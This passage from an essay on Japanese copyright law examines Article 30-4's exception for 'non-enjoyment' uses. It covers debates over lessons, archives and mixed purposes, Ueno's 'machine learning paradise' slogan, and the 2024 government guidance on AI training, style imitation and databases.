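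Fukui and Ikemura disagreed most sharply about whether a teacher may play a copyrighted piece in a music lesson. Maeda thought the article could apply if students practised purely for technique, for example by playing to a machine that scored them. But most lessons also involve enjoying the music together. Fukui replied that performers are intermediaries who have to learn a piece before an audience can enjoy it. He saw a lesson as a step towards delivering the work, unlike reading a book to learn from it. He also asked whether society would accept that nobody could teach a piece without the owner's permission.

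Ikemura asked why schools taught Japanese pop songs when they could use classical pieces that needed no licence. He answered that students liked the songs, and that this was enjoyment. Fukui said that someone who wants to perform pop songs has to practise them. Akiyama agreed with Ikemura on the law, reasoning that people still get satisfaction from the music during the lesson even if they intend to play for others later. He thought that whether schools should need permission was a separate social question.

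Maeda thought that people enjoy a work if they perceive the borrowed expression and take any feeling from it, even if the author intended something else. Supporters of parody sometimes argue that nobody enjoys the original author's thoughts because the parodist replaces the author's message, but Maeda thought this required too much for enjoyment. Okumura added that parody in the American legal sense criticises the original, so it has to convey some of the original's thoughts or feelings. A Japanese parodist would also have to deal with the author's separate right to object to alterations.

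Ueno did not take a side on lessons or parody. He explained his view of enjoyment when Fukui asked whether copying works solely to preserve them in "dark archives", which are not shown to the public, was a non-enjoyment use. Films decay and other works disappear while archivists are still looking for the owners.

Ueno thought Article 30-4 might cover archival copying if preservation was really all that would happen, but would be difficult to apply if the copies might lead to enjoyment. Because the exception depends on whether a work is used for enjoyment, it is broad for data analysis but narrow for archives. Ikemura was firmer, saying that archivists ultimately preserve works so that people can enjoy them. Okumura compared archiving to copying a music file on a computer. Nobody enjoys the song during the copying, but the owner makes the copy to listen to it later. Copying for later computer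 processing would be different.

Fukui objected that archivists often do not know how their archives will be used. Okumura suspected that leaving the future use unspecified would itself count against them, at least on the government's reading of the article.

### Mixed purposes

That reading concerns people who have more than one purpose. While the upper house committee was considering the bill, a member named Onoda asked about companies that play music to test a new instrument. According to Maeda's slides, the government's witness, Nakaoka, answered that the article would not apply if enjoyment was also a purpose, even if it was not the main one. Onoda worried about a developer who happened to hear an AI system playing music and was moved by it. If that counted as enjoyment, almost everything would, so Onoda urged the government to look only at the main purpose.

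The Agency kept to the stricter view in its 2019 guidance. In one of its examples, an electronics shop plays a commercial Blu-ray disc all day so that customers can compare the picture quality of its televisions. The shop knows that some customers will simply watch the film and does nothing to prevent this. In another, a teacher hands out copies of a famous manga for students in a drawing class to imitate. The Agency thought that Article 30-4 did not apply in either case because enjoyment was one of the purposes.

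Seeing or hearing a work does not always count as enjoying it, so the rule is less strict than it sounds. An engineer who prints a painting to check a printer's colours has to look at the result, but the Agency does not normally regard that as enjoyment. The Agency considers the circumstances as well as the stated aim, so a company could not show a film to a large audience and avoid the rule by calling the screening a test of technology for moving people's emotions.

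At the end of the panel, Okumura argued again that the rule was too strict. The only other exceptions in the Copyright Act with the words "not for the purpose of" are those for non-profit uses, and lawyers generally accept that a non-profit user may charge enough to cover costs. He argued that, by analogy, Article 30-4 should tolerate a small amount of enjoyment. In his slides, Maeda agreed that enjoyment as a secondary purpose takes a use outside the article, but thought that a very slight element of enjoyment need not do so if enjoyment was not in substance a purpose of the use.

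The economic rationale gives Okumura and Maeda some support. An employee who likes the tune while testing a piano does not cost the composer a sale, whereas a shop that shows a film to the public all day comes much closer to a use that owners normally charge for. Ueno did not address mixed purposes directly, but his answer about archives suggests a stricter view. Taken literally, it would be stricter than the Agency's position, because almost any stored copy, including the texts in an AI training set, might one day lead to enjoyment. But Article 30-4 refers to the user's purpose, not every possible later use, and the Act deals separately with copies diverted to other purposes. Under the current Article 47-7, for example, someone who has made copies under Article 30-4 may not rely on that permission to distribute them to the public for enjoyment.

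## How Ueno explained Article 30-4 in Japan and abroad, and how others responded

### "Machine learning paradise"

By the time of the Meiji panel in January 2019, Ueno had been promoting Japanese copyright law to AI developers for more than a year. The earliest text he cites for the phrase "machine learning paradise" is a column he wrote for a Waseda research centre on 9 September 2017, eight months before the Diet passed Article 30-4, so he coined it for old Article 47-7. He cites the column in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, which the Japan office of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) published in February 2026. He also says there that he had been urging people to use the exception since 2016.

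In a 2017 yearbook on patent information, Ueno wrote that the Diet had not had machine learning in mind when it passed the exception in 2009, but that the exception suited it extremely well. A developer could, he wrote, load every film by Hayao Miyazaki into a computer to build an AI that made new films in Miyazaki's style, or do the same with Akira Toriyama's manga. He stressed that companies could do this for profit, whereas the British exception of 2014 covered only analysis for non-commercial research. The works could come from any country, and the developer could be foreign. Whenever he lectured abroad on AI and copyright, he told audiences that Japan was a machine learning paradise and that they should come there to develop AI.

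The law firm STORIA took up the slogan in *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*, crediting Ueno and calling it apt. It also repeated the invitation, for a legal reason. The copyright law that applies is generally that of the country where the work is used, which is hard to determine when a developer in one country uses a server in another. STORIA was almost certain that the exception applied if the developer and the server were both in Japan, so it advised developers to come in person.

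In *Is Japan still a machine learning paradise?* (2024), two other lawyers, Okamoto and Yoshikawa, attribute the phrase to Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and connect it with the 2018 provision. LeCun may well have used it, but Ueno's column is older than that provision.

Ueno kept using the phrase "machine learning paradise" after the law changed. In November 2021 he put it in the subtitle of a five-page article for the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, "Information analysis and copyright: Japan as a 'machine learning paradise'". Legal writers now often cite that article for the phrase.

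### Explaining the article to foreign lawyers

In the same year Ueno presented the law to foreign specialists in *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes* (Ueno 2021), published in the journal *GRUR International*. He described the three flexible exceptions as very different from American fair use and from British fair dealing, under which a court asks whether a use for a listed purpose was fair. He drew particular attention to text and data mining, the usual foreign term for information analysis, which Article 30-4 permits even for commercial purposes.

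He also combined the council's economic reasoning with the theory he had given at the Meiji panel, that copyright does not properly extend to non-enjoyment uses. This makes his position easier to test and to attack. Once publishers sell licences for AI training, a developer who trains without one deprives them of a payment. Ueno then has to explain why copyright should not protect that payment.

He suggested that other countries could learn from the theory when writing exceptions or deciding what copyright covers. Some European scholars already held similar views. Ueno's slides for a Tokyo lecture in February 2024 quote a 2019 article by Rossana Ducato and Alain Strowel, who argued that a person infringes copyright only by using a work "as a work". Someone who mines a text uses it as a source of data, and no public enjoys it. Ducato and Strowel thought courts could apply this test without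 an express exception, and that it would also allow copying to check for plagiarism or mistakes.

The slides sort the possible justifications for data-mining rules into three approaches. The first, found in the European Union's 2019 directive, emphasises innovation. The second, taken by some scholars, starts from a right to research that the law must balance against copyright. Ueno placed Japan in the third, which relies on limits inherent in copyright itself. He compared this with trade mark law, which lets a company use another firm's mark if the use does not indicate where goods come from.

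A legislature's justification for the rule affects how it drafts it. A legislature that wants to help research has a reason to favour researchers, while one that believes owners have no legitimate interest at stake has little reason to consider who does the analysis or whether they will profit. Ueno's comparison of five laws shows how much further Japan's law went than the others.

| | Britain | EU | Switzerland | Singapore | Japan |
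|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial analysis | No | Yes, unless the owner opts out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts other than copying | No | No | No | Only to verify results or for joint research | Yes |
| Works obtained without lawful access | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on contract terms that block analysis | Yes | For academic research only | No | Yes | No |

The last row is the only one in which Japan does not lead. Ueno ranked the Japanese rule as the broadest but noted that it does not stop copyright owners from restricting analysis by contract or technical measures. Unlike an EU owner, a Japanese owner has no statutory right to opt out, but may be able to get some of the same protection through a website's terms of use.

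Japanese industry did not always welcome the label. In *Our Thoughts on Training Data and Copyright*, Murakami (2024) told WIPO that Japan's law on machine learning was not that "different" or "paradise". Murakami was speaking in March 2024 for the Japan Intellectual Property Association, which has 1,361 member companies. In a January 2024 article that Ueno quotes in his slides, Maeda thought the label was not unreasonable, since Japan does not impose many of the conditions found abroad, but denied that the exception was too broad. He thought it permits only uses in which owners have no interest that the law should protect.

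### Creators and generative AI

Creators saw the exception very differently once generative AI became widely available in 2023. In February 2024 Ueno and Okumura published an edited book, *AIと著作権* ("AI and Copyright"). Okumura's preface describes how writers, illustrators, singers and actors feared that developers were stealing their work in the name of machine learning. They also feared that AI would mass-produce competing works, take over their markets and eventually exhaust the culture it drew on.

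Ueno's introductory chapter is much calmer, and in it he described both the hopes and the fears about generative AI as somewhat excessive. A government committee had considered computer-generated works as early as 1972, and another studied them exclusively for almost eight years, from 1986 to 1993. He expected generative AI to become unremarkable before long, and urged scholars to look for theories that would remain consistent over time. The history shows that the legal questions were old, but it does little to answer an illustrator's complaint, because those committees did not have to deal with systems that could produce competing pictures in seconds.

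Ueno's more useful reply was to distinguish training from output. In a newspaper article of 26 February 2024, he explained that Japan's exception permits training but does not excuse infringement in what a model generates. A person who uses an AI image can infringe copyright if the image shares original expression with a picture in the training data, even if that person has never seen the picture. In his slides, he expressed hope that engineers would develop ways to block unlawful output while training remained free.

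The government meanwhile asked a subcommittee of the Copyright Subdivision, this time with Ueno as a member, to clarify the law. The subcommittee met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024, and the public sent 24,938 comments on its draft, 73 of them from organisations. On 15 March 2024 the subcommittee published *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), known in English as the General Understanding. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, the aim was to address people's concerns without waiting for court precedents. The document does not bind the courts, and the subcommittee expected to revise it as cases accumulated and technology changed.

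### Training a model to reproduce a work

The subcommittee kept the Agency's strict rule on mixed purposes and applied it to training. Its main example is a developer who further trains an existing model, intending it to output all or part of the original expression in the training data. Further training on a small amount of data can also fall outside the article, depending on the facts.

Yasuyuki Echi, a copyright scholar at Kyoto University, and the former judge Makiko Takabe disagreed with this approach. The Act lists information analysis as an example of a non-enjoyment use, so in their view such analysis always qualifies. Ueno found the subcommittee's position understandable because Article 47-5 already covers analysis services that show minor extracts. If Article 30-4 also allowed copying meant to lead to such outputs, developers could largely ignore the conditions in Article 47-5.

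This answer on mixed purposes is clearer than the one Ueno gave in 2019, and milder than his remarks about archives suggested. He looks at the developer's purpose during training and treats later outputs only as evidence of that purpose.

The subcommittee debated how strong that evidence was. Its draft of 20 December 2023 said that an enjoyment purpose might be inferred if a model frequently produced material overlapping with its training data. Ueno objected in a written opinion on 2 January 2024 that companies might think they would lose the exception unless they prevented such "frequent" overlap. The subcommittee added the word "remarkably". Under the final text, overlap that occurs remarkably often is one factor from which a court could infer an enjoyment purpose, but it does not prove one.

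Developers who want to show part of a work may be able to rely on Article 47-5 instead. The subcommittee thought this article could cover retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system searches a set of documents and summarises what it finds. Any extracts shown must be minor and incidental to the service, and Ueno expected these limits to become a major issue in Japan.

Matsushita (2025), a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, went further than Ueno in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について* ("On applying Article 30-4 to machine learning"). Matsushita argued that training cannot have an enjoyment purpose, because people do not normally perceive the works during it and the result is a set of numbers. Generating an image from the model is a separate act, often done by someone else. Copyright owners can sue over infringing outputs, so on this view they lose nothing if Article 30-4 covers all training.

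Matsushita found support in a government briefing paper of January 2018, which justified the exception for machine learning on the ground that people do not normally perceive the works. But Matsushita also cited an opposing example from Sawada, one of the officials who worked on the bill. If a company scans books for customers with fully automatic machines, nobody reads them during the scanning, but Article 30-4 does not apply because the customers will read the files. A developer who trains a model so that it will give users a particular novel is in much the same position. Matsushita replied that the customer's file comes directly from the scanning, whereas a model needs further input before it produces anything.

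That distinction is convincing when one company trains a model and an unrelated user misuses it. It is weaker when the developer planned the output from the start, although Matsushita would apply it even then to keep the law predictable. The distinction would also prevent copyright owners from objecting to the training itself, so they would have to pursue claims over the outputs.

### Imitating one creator's style

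In 2017, Ueno used Miyazaki's films and Toriyama's manga to show what the law allowed. The subcommittee later treated such examples as a hard case. A developer might train a model only on one creator's works and then produce large numbers of pictures in the same style. Copyright does not protect style, so the pictures do not infringe if they share no original expression with the originals. But some members thought the training could fall under the proviso, because the pictures might displace demand for the creator's own work.

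The subcommittee gave the usual view, that this does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. It then recorded "a certain number of opinions" to the contrary, on the ground that those interests need not be limited to the damage that infringement causes. Ueno noted that this was the only place where the members put a minority view in the main text instead of a footnote. A 2025 article in the journal of CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, lists such training among the kinds that may be unlawful, without identifying this as the minority view.

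Ueno sided with the majority. He argued that harm from competition in style is not harm to anything copyright protects, so it can hardly be "unreasonable" under the proviso. He compared it to reverse engineering, in which an engineer may study a program and write a rival that uses the same unprotected algorithms. This can cost the first program's owner money, but Ueno doubted that the proviso would prevent it. He also worried that the minority view would discourage developers from building specialised models.

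The comparison with reverse engineering is his most effective argument, because everyone accepts that Article 30-4 permits reverse engineering. Matsushita reached the same conclusion, arguing that the proviso protects only income from non-enjoyment markets, such as the sale of data for analysis. The minority's strongest point is that the Diet's wording refers to the owner's "interests" in general and does not restrict the proviso to cases in which someone copies protected expression.

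### Databases and news articles

Old Article 47-7 had excluded only databases made for people who analyse data. The Diet replaced this exclusion with the general proviso, which raised the question of whether the exception had become narrower in some respects. Ueno argued that it had not, and that anyone who could record or adapt works for computer analysis before 2019 could still do so, unless they were copying such a database. He relied on the council's view that non-enjoyment uses normally do no harm, and on a May 2018 resolution of the upper house committee that uses covered by the old exceptions should remain lawful. For acts the Diet had newly permitted, such as distributing training data, he accepted that the proviso might also apply in cases that did not involve these databases.

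Ueno cites Echi (2020), in *AI生成物・機械学習と著作権法* ("AI-generated works, machine learning and copyright law"), for the contrary view. Echi reads the main part of Article 30-4 more broadly than the subcommittee but gives the proviso more force than Ueno does. The subcommittee did not take a clear position.

It did give examples involving websites. A publisher might let people read articles for free but charge developers for access to a database of the same articles arranged for analysis. If a developer avoids the fee by copying a large set of articles from the website, and the set reproduces the original expression of the database, the proviso may apply. It may also apply before the publisher starts selling the database. One sign of a planned sale would be technical measures that block copying for AI training, together with a record of making or licensing such databases.

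The members argued intensely over this passage, and Ueno thought the final wording was quite hard to understand. He insisted on three limits. First, the database must be a copyright work, creative in how it selects or arranges information, and must be organised for analysis. An ordinary article database does not qualify just because its owner offers licences for data mining. Second, the developer's copies must reproduce what is creative about the database, such as its choice of which events to cover. Third, even then, the developer infringes copyright in the database and not in the individual articles. After Ueno raised this last point repeatedly, the subcommittee added the words "in relation to the relevant database work" to the final text.

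The addition matters to individual authors. In July 2024 the Agency issued a checklist telling owners they could legally prevent unauthorised training by having their works sold as part of a training database. Ueno warned that this could mislead them, because under the General Understanding the author of a single article still could not rely on the copyright in that article. A newspaper may therefore be able to stop a developer even when a freelance writer cannot.

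### Whether creators lose anything

In *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* ("AI, machine learning and individual rights"), Kurita (2025) of Nagoya University pointed out that developers would face prohibitive costs if they had to identify every copyright owner online and ask for consent, and that letting owners withdraw their material could make AI systems less accurate. But Kurita regarded the right to refuse a use and bargain over its price as an important protection for creators' economic independence.

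On that reasoning, free training takes something valuable from creators, and its supporters have to show that the benefits to others justify this. Ueno's theory avoids this balancing because, under it, creators never had a proper claim to control the use. But he was less certain of the theory than his slogan suggests. At the end of his Tokyo slides, he asked whether it was self-evident that non-enjoyment uses fall outside the proper scope of copyright, and whether technology might change the answer. A critic could reply that generative AI has already changed it, since people now enjoy the output of the analysis.

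The government has so far relied mainly on guidance. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes ministries and agencies working within existing law instead of creating a separate system for AI. Tamura (2025), in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* ("Copyright issues surrounding generative AI"), noted that there were still no reported Japanese cases on whether AI output can be a copyright work. Ueno is still explaining Article 30-4 abroad, and his website lists a lecture in Madrid in April 2027 on the non-enjoyment exception and "the limits of text and data mining".
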